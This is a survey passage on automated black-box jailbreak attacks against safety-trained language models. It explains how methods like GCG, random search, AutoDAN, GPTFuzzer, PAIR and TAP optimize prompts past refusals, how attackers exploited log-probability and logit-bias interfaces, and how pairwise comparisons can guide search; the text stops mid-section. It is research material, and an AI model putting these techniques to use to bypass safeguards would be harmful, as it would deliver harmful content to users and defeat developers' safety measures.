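# Black-box jailbreaks guided by pairwise preferences

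## What a jailbreak attacker can see and how success is counted

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it should refuse. Safety training comes late in a model's development. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, describe it as fine-tuning that steers a model toward answers people judge safe and toward refusing harmful requests. A refusal is usually a sentence or two long. Andriushchenko and colleagues repeat two explanations from earlier work for why the training leaves gaps: a model's other abilities can conflict with its safety goals, and refusal may not carry over to every kind of input the model can handle.

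People found the first jailbreaks by hand, which is slow. Much of the later work automates the search by repeatedly changing a prompt and keeping each change only if some sign, called the search signal, suggests that it helped. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send prompts and read the responses, so the signal is hard to get. One recent source is the pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two candidates is better, without a score for either. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) obtained these judgements from the target model, which is the model under attack. Whether this is worth doing depends on what else the attacker can see.

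### Three levels of access

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The logarithm of a token's probability is its log-probability.

An attacker with full access has the model's weights, as anyone does when the developer has published them. One query can then include a backward pass through the network, which yields a gradient. The gradient estimates how the chance of a compliant opening would change if the input changed. Suppose the attacker is adjusting an adversarial suffix, which is text at the end of the request that the search alters to weaken refusal. If the suffix has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 32,000, a single query gives rough estimates for 640,000 possible one-token swaps. Because the gradient is a rather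 weak signal, as Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, gradient attacks still test their best candidates one by one.

An attacker who can see log-probabilities but not weights gets a number for each prompt. If a change to the prompt raises the log-probability of a compliant first word from −9.0 to −8.6, that word has become about one and a half times as likely. The model would still refuse nearly every time, but the attacker can tell that the change helped and keep it.

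An attacker with text-only access sees only the model's reply. The search ends if the model complies, while the attacker learns from a refusal that the prompt failed that time.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to put these differences on one scale. They write $Z$ for whatever the attacker observes in one query and $T$ for the hidden fact the attacker wants, such as whether an attack succeeds. The mutual information $I(Z;T)$ is the number of bits that $Z$ gives away about $T$. To bring the chance of error down to $\varepsilon$, they argue, an attacker needs at least

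$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries. For a 1% error the numerator is about 6.6, so a leak of 0.01 bits per query means some 660 queries and a leak of 0.1 bits means 66. They then ran attacks that adapt to each reply on seven models, with three goals (extracting hidden instructions, jailbreaking, and recovering deleted knowledge). Success took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred with logits added, and a few dozen when the model's written-out reasoning was visible.

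The inequality can't be right for large leaks. If $T$ is a yes-or-no fact and a reply fully reveals it, that reply carries at most one bit and a single query is enough, but the formula requires 6.6. The inequality makes more sense as a scaling rule for small leaks, which are the usual case in jailbreaking. The measured query counts did fall in proportion to the leak, as the rule predicts. The round figures are averages over quite different tasks, so they are a poor guide to how many queries any particular jailbreak needs.

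### How log-probabilities became scarce

Until about September 2023, OpenAI's customers could submit a text and get the log-probability of every token in it. An attacker could score a prompt by appending the desired reply and adding up the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens. OpenAI then removed the feature for tokens supplied in the prompt, as Hayase and colleagues recount, but attackers could still get the same values at a higher price by combining two other features. The interface listed the log-probabilities of the few most likely next tokens, and a setting called logit bias let customers add a number to any token's score. An attacker could raise an unlikely token's score until it appeared in the list, read its log-probability, and correct for the increase.

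Access did not shrink steadily. OpenAI added log-probabilities for generated tokens to Chat Completions, its interface for conversational models, on 15 December 2023, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The second restriction followed in March 2024, around the 4th according to developers in the forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*. After that, logit bias no longer changed which tokens appeared in the `top_logprobs` list.

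Jailbreaks seem to have had little to do with the interface changes. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the same pair of features to extract the weights of the entire final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They disclosed the method privately, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

Andriushchenko and colleagues write that this made attacks built on logit bias ineffective, but Hayase and colleagues say that as of May 2024 a binary search could still recover the hidden values, at significantly greater cost. Either way, attacks that needed only the log-probability of a likely first word remained possible, and Andriushchenko and colleagues ran one against GPT-4o.

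Log-probabilities have since become less available. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 without support for them. For the whole GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request that has reasoning switched on. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

Anthropic's Claude models do not expose log-probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, which covers a layer that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability and logit-bias settings as ignored and the log-probability field in the response as always empty. Ignoring the bias setting also matters because *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that an interface that accepts biases can leak logits through rounding even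 when it returns only tokens.

Withholding numbers did not make Claude safe. Andriushchenko and colleagues jailbroke every Claude model they tried, either by reusing an attack built on a different model (a transfer attack) or by prefilling, where the interface lets the user write the first words of the model's reply. But a provider can withdraw prefilling, and transfer works badly when the stand-in model is unlike the target. Hayase and colleagues cite an earlier result in which suffixes made on the open model Vicuna worked 46% of the time on GPT-4 and 2% of the time on Claude. Someone who wants to search directly against a model like Claude or GPT-6 Astra has to guide the search using the text the model returns.

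### The attacker's problem, and why a refusal is so little help

Let $x$ be a harmful request, $M$ the target model and $M(x')$ its reply to a prompt $x'$. Let $C(x)$ be the constraint set, meaning the prompts the attacker allows as versions of $x$. For suffix attacks, Zhang and colleagues define it as

$$C(x) = \{\,x \oplus s : |s| \le L\,\},$$

the request with any suffix $s$ of at most $L$ tokens joined to its end. Finally, let $J(x, y)$ be a judge, a model or classifier that returns 1 if the reply $y$ is a harmful answer to $x$ and 0 otherwise. The attacker's problem is then

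$$\text{find } x' \in C(x) \text{ such that } J(x, M(x')) = 1.$$

An attacker can't try every suffix. Andriushchenko and colleagues used suffixes of 25 tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (about the size of GPT-4's) there are $10^{125}$ possible suffixes. The attacker has to move from bad prompts to better ones, which requires telling which of two failed prompts came closer to working.

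If a model complies with prompt A once in 100,000 tries and with prompt B once in 500, B is 200 times better and worth building on. But an attacker who sees only text and tries each prompt once will get two refusals 99.8% of the time, quite possibly with the same wording. The attacker would need about 1,500 tries of B for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, and repetition doesn't help at all if the model always picks its most likely token. An attacker who can see log-probabilities would get about −11.5 for A and −6.2 for B, and would know after two queries that B is better.

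When one prompt in a thousand succeeds, learning whether a prompt worked gives the attacker about 0.011 bits of information on average, most of it from the rare successes.

Real refusals vary. Some models explain why they refuse or answer in part, and an attacker can sometimes infer progress from that. How much this helps probably depends on the target. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that picks its next strategy from the target's replies. Within 100 calls, it jailbroke 92.0% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 38.5% and 16.0% on OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models. They suggest that the gpt-oss models' highly uniform refusals gave it too little feedback. Those models also resisted most attacks better, so some of the drop has other causes. Still, a method that resamples random variations of the prompt and uses no feedback fell much less,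 from 96.0% to 92.0% and 71.0%.

An attacker can get around a blank refusal by asking the model to compare two prompts. This fails if the model also refuses to compare them, which Zhang and colleagues saw with GPT-4o mini.

### Judges, requests and budgets

There are too many replies to read by hand, so an automated judge, which sometimes makes mistakes, decides what counts as a jailbreak. Researchers use different judges and criteria. Andriushchenko and colleagues had GPT-4 score replies from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a success. Zhang and colleagues used two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o mini, and counted a success when a judge found harmful content. Kaneko and Baldwin counted any reply that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged.

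The requests come from standard collections. A common one is AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 together with the best-known gradient attack. Many papers use only 50 of its requests, which Chao and colleagues chose to be distinct and diverse. With so few requests, each one counts for two percentage points of the success rate, and a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of roughly 14 points.

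The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which depends on the query budget $B$, the maximum number of calls the attack may make to the target model for each request. He and colleagues prefer to measure the budget in calls rather than computing time because an outsider can count calls, and because providers limit them and may suspend accounts that send many suspicious prompts. Every reply the target generates uses one call, so asking the target for a comparison also uses up budget, even though its answer can never be a jailbreak.

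Write $y_{i,b}$ for the reply to the $b$-th prompt tried on request $x_i$. He and colleagues count a request as jailbroken if any reply within the budget passes the judge, and average over the $n$ requests:

$$\text{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{1 \le b \le B} J(x_i, y_{i,b}).$$

This is ASR per request. ASR per attempt divides the number of successful replies by the number of prompts tried.

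The two can be far apart. Suppose an attack takes on ten requests and stops work on each as soon as it succeeds. Four requests fall on the 5th call, four on the 15th, and two never do. Here is that one run, cut off at three different budgets:

| Budget per request | Requests jailbroken | Total calls | ASR per request | ASR per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 of 10 | 50 | 40% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 4 of 10 | 80 | 40% | 5.0% |
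| 20 | 8 of 10 | 120 | 80% | 6.7% |

With a budget of 20 calls, someone could truthfully report the attack's success rate as 80% or 6.7%, depending on the measure. Raising the budget from 5 calls to 20 doubles the first figure and lowers the second.

A low success rate per attempt can give a defender false comfort. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed 63% of the time.

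Some papers use "attempt" to mean a single prompt, and others use it to mean a whole run of the search, restarted from scratch. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite an attack that rewrites requests as persuasive appeals, which had a published ASR on Llama-2-Chat-7B of 92% with ten restarts and 46% with one.

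## How gradient, log-probability, genetic and template attacks choose their next prompt

Labels such as "genetic" and "fuzzing" describe how an automated attack changes its prompts. The access an attack needs depends on its search signal, which may be very different for two attacks with the same label.

### Gradient search

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known gradient attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It leaves the request $x$ alone and alters an adversarial suffix $s$, which was 20 tokens long in their experiments. To tell whether the suffix is improving, GCG computes how unlikely the target model finds a compliant opening $a$, made up of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_H$:

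$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log p(a_h \mid x \oplus s,\ a_1, \dots, a_{h-1}).$$

Zou and colleagues search for a suffix that makes the model open its answer by restating the request, and they rely on the model to continue once it has started to comply. They didn't target a complete harmful answer because many different answers would do, and the attacker can't know which one the model would give. They also avoided a one-word target because the search might then find a suffix that makes the model agree to something else.

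In each round, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist the 256 most promising tokens at each of the 20 positions. It then draws 512 of these 5,120 swaps at random, computes the true loss for each, and makes the swap with the lowest loss. A run of 500 rounds takes 256,000 loss evaluations.

On open models from 2023, GCG jailbroke 99% of requests on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B-Chat when it optimized a separate suffix for each request. Surprisingly, a single suffix optimized for 25 requests did better on Llama-2, working on 84% of 100 new requests. One likely reason is that the shared search began with one request and added the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, so it started on the harder requests with a suffix that already worked on others.

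GCG needs the target's weights, so an attacker can only use it against a closed model as a transfer attack. The often-quoted 46% success rate for transfer to GPT-4 is the share of requests for which at least one of four suffixes worked; the best single suffix reached 34.5%. Longer optimization didn't always help. In a 500-round run, the success rate on black-box models rose in the first half and then fell, even though the loss on the source models was still falling slowly. By then the search was probably overfitting to the source models.

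GCG's suffixes are also mostly gibberish, which makes them easy to filter. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested a filter that blocks prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The filter cut GCG's success rate from 97% to 39% on Vicuna-7B and from 45% to zero on Llama-2.

Hayase and colleagues noticed that GCG needs the target's weights only for its first stage, which shortlists candidate prompts. The second stage needs just the loss, which an attacker can compute from log-probabilities. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), therefore uses a local open model to make the shortlist. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, GCQ scored 8,192 random one-token changes on the local model each round and sent the best 32 to the target.

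GCQ's task was harder than jailbreaking because it had to make the target output one exact harmful string. Transferring GCG suffixes directly produced none of the strings on any of the four model pairs tested. GCQ got 79.6% of the strings out of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct for at most ten cents each, although 28% needed no search because the starting prompt already worked. The local model, Mistral 7B, had no safety training. It therefore had no refusals to overcome, which made it useless for building transfer attacks, but it could still help pick which changes to try.

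Hayase and colleagues then dropped the local model and the gradient. Their query-only variant tries one random swap at each position, finds the position where the loss fell most, and spends its remaining tests there. This way of allocating tests halved the number of loss queries that GCG needed on Vicuna-7B when gradients were available, and still beat the original GCG by about 30% without them. These figures suggest that the gradient was saving about a third of the queries, so it is useful but far from essential. The loss is harder to do without, and Hayase and colleagues left attacks on text-only interfaces, which don't expose it, to future work.

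### Log-probability search

Andriushchenko and colleagues used an even simpler search. They put the request into a hand-written template and add a suffix $s_t$. Each iteration changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place to make a new suffix $s'$, and keeps it only if a compliant first word $a_1$ becomes more likely:

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} s' & \text{if } \log p(a_1 \mid x \oplus s') > \log p(a_1 \mid x \oplus s_t), \\ s_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

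This is hill climbing, a search that makes a small change, keeps it if it seems better, and repeats. The search could run for up to 10,000 iterations, with up to ten restarts. The one-word target that Zou and colleagues had avoided caused no obvious trouble, probably because the template already set the form of the reply.

The starting point mattered a great deal. In what they call self-transfer, Andriushchenko and colleagues first find a suffix for an easy request and then start the search on a harder request from that suffix. These are their success rates per request, on 50 requests with GPT-4 as the judge:

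| Target model | Template alone | With random search | With random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Hayase and colleagues also found that the attack's success depended on the starting prompt. When they replaced their designed prompt with random tokens, GCQ produced only 2 of 20 target strings within the budget.

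A search also needs to look among the right prompts, however good its signal is. Random search with self-transfer jailbroke R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, on only 12% of requests. When Andriushchenko and colleagues gave the prompt a different structure that R2D2's training hadn't covered, they reached 90% before any search and 100% with it. On GPT-4o, random search added little to their standard template. A template written for GPT-4o reached 72% by itself and 100% with search and self-transfer.

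Noise is another problem. When Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, with every setting fixed, the log-probability of the most likely first token varied by about 0.1 and that of the fourth most likely by about 0.6. Variation of that size can hide a small improvement or make a useless change look good. Random search still mostly worked. Noise hardly affected GCQ's search, because the best and worst suffixes it kept usually differed in loss by at least 3, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.07. But noise did make about 10% of the successful prompts fail when Hayase and colleagues tried them again.

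An attacker can't run either search directly on models that hide their log-probabilities, such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra.

### Genetic search

In each round, a genetic algorithm scores every candidate in a population with a fitness function and picks parents, favouring the high scorers. It makes new candidates by crossover, which combines parts of two parents, and mutation, which makes a random change. Usually the best few candidates also survive unchanged, which is called elitism. The fitness function is the search signal, and the method doesn't require the fitness scores to come from a particular source.

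AutoDAN by Liu and colleagues, which is a different attack from AutoDAN-Turbo, evolves readable prompts. It starts with a jailbreak that a person wrote and has a language model rewrite it into variants that form the population. Crossover exchanges sentences between two prompts, and mutation has the language model rewrite a prompt again. A second level of the search works on individual words. Each word's score is the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, and high-scoring words replace near-synonyms in other prompts.

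The fitness of prompt $i$ is $S_i = \log p(a \mid \text{prompt } i)$, which is GCG's loss with the sign reversed. AutoDAN picks parents with probability

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}},$$

so a prompt with fitness −4 is about seven times as likely to become a parent as one with fitness −6. Both prompts might get the same refusal, and an attacker who saw only the refusals couldn't compute either number. AutoDAN therefore needs token probabilities as much as GCQ does. Liu and colleagues ran it on open models and attacked GPT-3.5 by transfer.

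AutoDAN jailbroke 61% of requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 2% for the original hand-written prompt. Liu and colleagues counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and a second check by a language model gave a similar figure (66%). Starting from the hand-written jailbreak helped here too, raising the success rate of a basic version of AutoDAN to 42%, from 27% with a generic instruction. The perplexity filter that stopped GCG on Llama-2 had no effect on AutoDAN. But Liu and colleagues say AutoDAN does poorly when Llama-2 has a robust system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). They compare this to a vanishing gradient, which suggests that the candidates' scores become too alike to guide selection.

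Hayase and colleagues adapted AutoDAN to their exact-string task. The simpler version produced 1 of 574 strings, and the two-level version produced none. The comparison was a little unfair, since AutoDAN's default settings gave it about as many queries as 128 rounds of GCQ, while GCQ could run for up to 500 rounds. But the gap in results is too large for the difference in queries to be the main reason. Edits that keep a prompt fluent may work well for getting a model to comply but poorly for controlling its exact words.

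A genetic attack can also manage with text alone. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, evolved suffixes of random tokens and computed their fitness from the target's replies. They used an embedding model $e$, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close each reply came to a compliant opening $a_i$. For a sample of 50 requests $x_i$, the fitness of a suffix is

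$$F(s) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \cos\big(e(M(x_i \oplus s)),\ e(a_i)\big).$$

Averaging over 50 requests lets the search compare suffixes even when replies are uniform. A single request shows only whether a suffix works, but across 50, a suffix that works three times ranks above one that works once. This requires 50 calls to the target for every candidate in every generation. With 100 generations and populations of 10 to 30, a run took between 50,000 and 150,000 queries.

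Lapid and colleagues report success rates above 90% in every configuration, but their judge checked only that the reply contained the compliant opening and none of a few refusal phrases, so it measured almost the same thing as the fitness function. One of their published successes opens compliantly and then gives advice about garden pests. Their rates were also higher on Llama-2 than on Vicuna, whereas GCG and AutoDAN were both much less successful on Llama-2. The experiment shows that a genetic search can steer a model's replies with text-only access, but it is poor evidence of how often the replies were harmful. Work on genetic suffix search for black-box models has continued, for example in *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026).

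### Templates and fuzzing

The simplest automated attack inserts the request into a fixed template and sends it, without searching for a better prompt. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey et al., 2023) tested ten popular templates from a website that collected them. On average, they worked on 56% of requests on Vicuna, 20% on GPT-3.5 and 3% on GPT-4, and never on Llama-2 or two Claude models. A template may also stop working once a developer trains the model against it.

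Small changes to a template can defeat that protection. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, found a template that worked on one version of ChatGPT and failed on its update. When they added some text at the start, it worked on both. They automated such changes with fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many altered inputs to see which ones break it. GPTFuzzer picks a template from a pool of human-written ones, has a language model alter it, inserts the request and queries the target. It adds the new template to the pool if the judge finds a jailbreak and discards it otherwise.

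The signal is thus a plain success or failure, which needs only text. GPTFuzzer uses it to decide which templates deserve more attention. In one version, each template gets the score

$$\bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is its average reward so far, $n$ the number of times the search has picked it, $N$ the total number of iterations and $c$ a constant. Take $N = 100$ and $c = 1$. A template with an average reward of 0.1 after 40 picks scores 0.57, and one with no success after 3 picks scores 1.52, so the less-tested template goes next. Because this rule can get stuck on the descendants of one early success, Yu and colleagues also built a tree-search version that spreads its choices more widely.

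They report success rates above 90% on ChatGPT and Llama-2, even when they started from templates that had failed. A target that refuses nearly everything is harder. If every $\bar{r}$ is zero, the formula always picks the template with the fewest tries, so the search just cycles through the templates. Refusals don't show which failed template came closer to succeeding.

The fuzzer *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier on the activations of selected neurons in the target model, which gives a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly they indicate harmful intent. The score is available as soon as the model has processed the prompt, so the search doesn't have to wait for a reply. NeuronFuzz uses the score's gradient to find which words of the template to change, and a separate language model proposes fluent replacements. The method found jailbreaks for 76% to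 100% of requests on five open models. It requires the model's weights, so it can attack closed models only with templates transferred from open ones. On six closed models, these templates had an average success rate of 44.1%, or 60.0% when an attacker could try the best five.

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, get a similar signal without access to the target's internals. Their attack, TriageFuzz, reads the activations of an open surrogate model. One measurement shows which words in the prompt contribute most to refusal, and an attacker model rewrites those parts. Another gives each failed prompt a refusal score $r_i$, which sets the prompt's share of the next round's variants:

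$$w_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the search favours low scores. With $\tau = 0.1$, a failed prompt scoring 0.6 gets about twenty times as many variants as one scoring 0.9. The search can therefore favour some failed prompts over others, even though the target has returned only refusals.

On Gemma-7B, TriageFuzz reached a 90% success rate within 18 queries per request, while the best competing method needed 62. It also jailbroke 84% of requests on GPT-4o within 25 queries. Both targets are older models. The approach depends on different models refusing similar things, which Chen and colleagues support with rank correlations of about 0.9 between most pairs of models' refusal scores. But they measured those correlations on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, which any two competent models would separate, so the correlations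 are weaker evidence that the models would agree on which of two failed jailbreaks came closer. Better evidence is that swapping the surrogate changed the success rate by at most three percentage points, and that choosing words at random clearly slowed the attack.

Other recent fuzzers differ in what they alter. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) mutates the chat template, the hidden formatting that separates system instructions from user messages. An attacker running an open model can change the template freely, but a hosted service normally applies its own. Mastermind, the attack in *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026), searches over combinations of strategies. It represents each candidate as a binary string with one bit per known strategy, carries out the resulting conversation, and uses the highest severity score from a judge to guide the search.

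Fuzzing can work without a search signal. LEST, the testing method in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), generates its prompts without using the target's replies, because it is meant to check whether a model behaves as its documentation says.

### Attacker models that rewrite the prompt

A language model can also search for prompts. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), by Chao and colleagues, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge classifies the reply as a jailbreak or not. If it isn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, and writes a new prompt. The attacker model also has to assess how its new prompt improves on earlier ones, but PAIR doesn't use this comparison to accept or reject prompts.

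PAIR needs only the target's text output and few queries. It ran 30 separate conversations of at most three prompts each, so it called the target at most 90 times per request. It jailbroke 88% of requests on Vicuna and 48% on GPT-4, but only 4% on Llama-2 and none on Claude 2.1. Chao and colleagues recommend many short conversations over a few long ones. With three prompts in a conversation, the attacker model can learn from at most two refusals, so much of PAIR's success probably comes from its many varied first attempts.

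In the 2024 version of the paper, the judge's score is just 0 or 1, so any finer information has to come from the wording of the reply. Chao and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the majority vote of three experts and chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier, because it mistook only 7% of harmless replies for jailbreaks. However, it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. These misses lower the reported success rate and can make the search discard a prompt that has already worked.

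*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues) extends PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). At each step, the attacker model writes $b$ variations of every prompt it has kept. Before querying the target, an evaluator model deletes variations that have drifted from the original request. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10, and TAP keeps the $w$ prompts with the highest scores. PAIR is the special case with one variation per step and no deletions.

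TAP jailbroke GPT-4o on 94% of requests, compared with 78% for PAIR, and used 60% fewer queries. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested TAP on GPT-4 Turbo with its parts removed one at a time. Limiting it to one variation per step cut the success rate from 84% to 48%. Removing pruning kept the success rate within 12 points of the full method's but nearly doubled the number of queries. The query counts exclude calls to the attacker and evaluator models, which cost money but don't alert the target's provider.

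TAP's score ranks failed prompts only if their replies differ. Suppose it has ten candidates and the target flatly refuses them all. Every reply scores 1, and TAP breaks the tie arbitrarily. PAIR's yes-or-no verdict has the same weakness. The comparison-guided hill climbing of Zhang and colleagues avoids absolute scores by asking which of two candidates is better. In the table, it stands last:

| Method | What it changes | Search signal | Access to the target | Where it struggles |
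|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Suffix tokens | Gradient, then loss on a compliant opening | Weights | Closed models; perplexity filters |
| GCQ | Suffix tokens | Loss on a local model, then on the target | Log-probabilities | Poor starting prompts; perplexity filters |
| Random search | Suffix tokens | Log-probability of a compliant first word | Log-probabilities | Poor starting points; noisy values |
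| AutoDAN | Sentences and words | Log-probability of a compliant opening | Log-probabilities | Robust system prompts; exact strings |
| Genetic search of Lapid and colleagues | Suffix tokens | Similarity of replies to a compliant opening | Text only | At least 50,000 queries; gibberish suffixes |
| Fixed templates | Only the inserted request | None | Text only | Models trained against them |
| GPTFuzzer | Template wording | Success or failure | Text only | Targets that refuse nearly everything |
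| NeuronFuzz | Template words | Internal activations and their gradient | Weights | Closed models |
| TriageFuzz | Refusal-prone parts of the prompt | Refusal score from a surrogate model | Text only | Possibly targets unlike the surrogate |
| PAIR | Whole prompt | Reply text and a yes-or-no verdict | Text only | Uniform refusals |
| TAP | Whole prompt | Reply text and a score from 1 to 10 | Text only | Tied scores |
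| Comparison-guided hill climbing | Suffix tokens | Which of two candidates is better | Text only | Targets that refuse to compare |

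## How answers to "which is better?" can steer a search

The random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues uses only whether a log-probability rises or falls, so a rise of 0.01 and a rise of 5 lead to the same decision. If the search instead received correct answers to "which of these two prompts is better?", it would make exactly the same moves, given the same random changes. An attacker with text-only access could therefore do without log-probabilities if the target model answered that question well enough. But models sometimes answer it wrongly, and some errors harm a search far more than others.

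### The scores behind a comparison

Someone who lifts two similar weights and says which is heavier will sometimes get it wrong, and will do so more often when the weights are close. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone described this in 1927 with a law of comparative judgement. Each item $i$ has a true value $s_i$, and a person's impression of the item is that value plus random noise. The person picks the item that gives the stronger impression. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\omega$ and is independent for the two items, then

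$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\omega\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 has nearly the same shape but is easier to calculate. It uses the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score does not change the percentages.

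Researchers mostly use the formula in reverse, collecting many comparisons and finding the scores that make the observed outcomes most probable. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) points out that comparing every item with every other takes many comparisons, since 500 items form 124,750 pairs. Hill climbing doesn't need all of these because it only checks whether a changed prompt is better than the current one, without ranking all prompts.

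Suppose a target's answers followed the Bradley–Terry formula, with the log-probability of a compliant first word as the score. A prompt that succeeds once in 500 tries would beat one that succeeds once in 100,000 in 99.5% of comparisons. But a single change to a suffix usually makes a much smaller difference. If it raises the log-probability from −9.0 to −8.6, the target would choose the better prompt only 60% of the time. A real model's answers may follow a different scale, but a search that moves in small steps still mostly compares prompts that are hard to tell apart.

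An attacker can still learn more from a comparison that is sometimes wrong than from a refusal. If each of two prompts is equally likely to be the better one beforehand, an answer that is right 75% of the time provides about 0.19 bits of information about which is better, compared with 0.011 bits from testing a prompt that works once in a thousand tries.

### Searching with an unreliable comparer

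Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, worked out how well a search can do with such answers. They consider someone who wants to minimize a function $f$ of $n$ variables but can't see its values. The only help is a comparison oracle, a source that takes two points $x$ and $y$ and names the one with the lower value. The oracle may be wrong, but its chance of being right is at least

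$$\frac{1}{2} + \min\{\delta_0,\ \mu\,|f(x) - f(y)|^{\kappa - 1}\}.$$

The second term is the oracle's edge over guessing. The constant $\delta_0$ caps it, $\mu$ sets its scale, and $\kappa$ controls how it depends on the gap between the two points. The edge is the same for every pair when $\kappa = 1$, but shrinks in proportion to the gap when $\kappa = 2$, as it does under Thurstone's normal noise. A constant edge is easier to analyse, but *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) calls it optimistic for real applications, where answers are usually least reliable near ties.

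The algorithm of Jamieson and colleagues picks one variable at random and looks for the lowest point along it by comparing points and narrowing the interval that must contain the minimum, much as in a binary search. Because any single answer may be wrong, it repeats each comparison until the answer is statistically clear.

The results apply to strongly convex functions, which are shaped like a bowl with no flat areas, whose slope changes at a limited rate. After $T$ comparisons, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than about $e^{-cT/n}$ for $\kappa = 1$, or $\sqrt{n/T}$ for $\kappa = 2$. In the second case, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Surprisingly, the same square-root limit applies to a search that uses noisy values of $f$ instead of comparisons.

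Comparisons also work well when there is no noise. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) shows that minimizing a smooth convex function takes as many exact comparisons in the worst case as it would exact function values, up to logarithmic factors.

A comparison doesn't depend on the scale of the function. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) illustrates this with three functions of the distance from a point: the distance itself, its logarithm (after adding 1), and a version with a sudden jump. Their graphs look very different, but all three functions put any two points in the same order, so a search guided by comparisons would take the same path on each. Similarly, an attacker who relies on comparisons doesn't need to know whether a prompt's chance of success is one in a thousand or one in a million.

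The missing scale weakens the guarantees for hill climbing. Scheinberg and Xiong explain that the better guarantees for direct search, the family of methods that includes hill climbing, rely on accepting a step only if it improves the function by some minimum amount. A bare comparison can't confirm that. Versions that use only comparisons exist, but their worst-case guarantees allow an exponential running time.

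Repeating a question and taking the majority answer can make up for a weak comparer if its errors are independent, but the number of votes needed rises with the inverse square of the comparer's edge over guessing. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, a search needs nine votes from a comparer that is right 75% of the time, about 65 from one that is right 60% of the time, and about 270 from one that is right 55% of the time.

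### What carries over to text

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, and several of the conditions behind these results don't hold for it.

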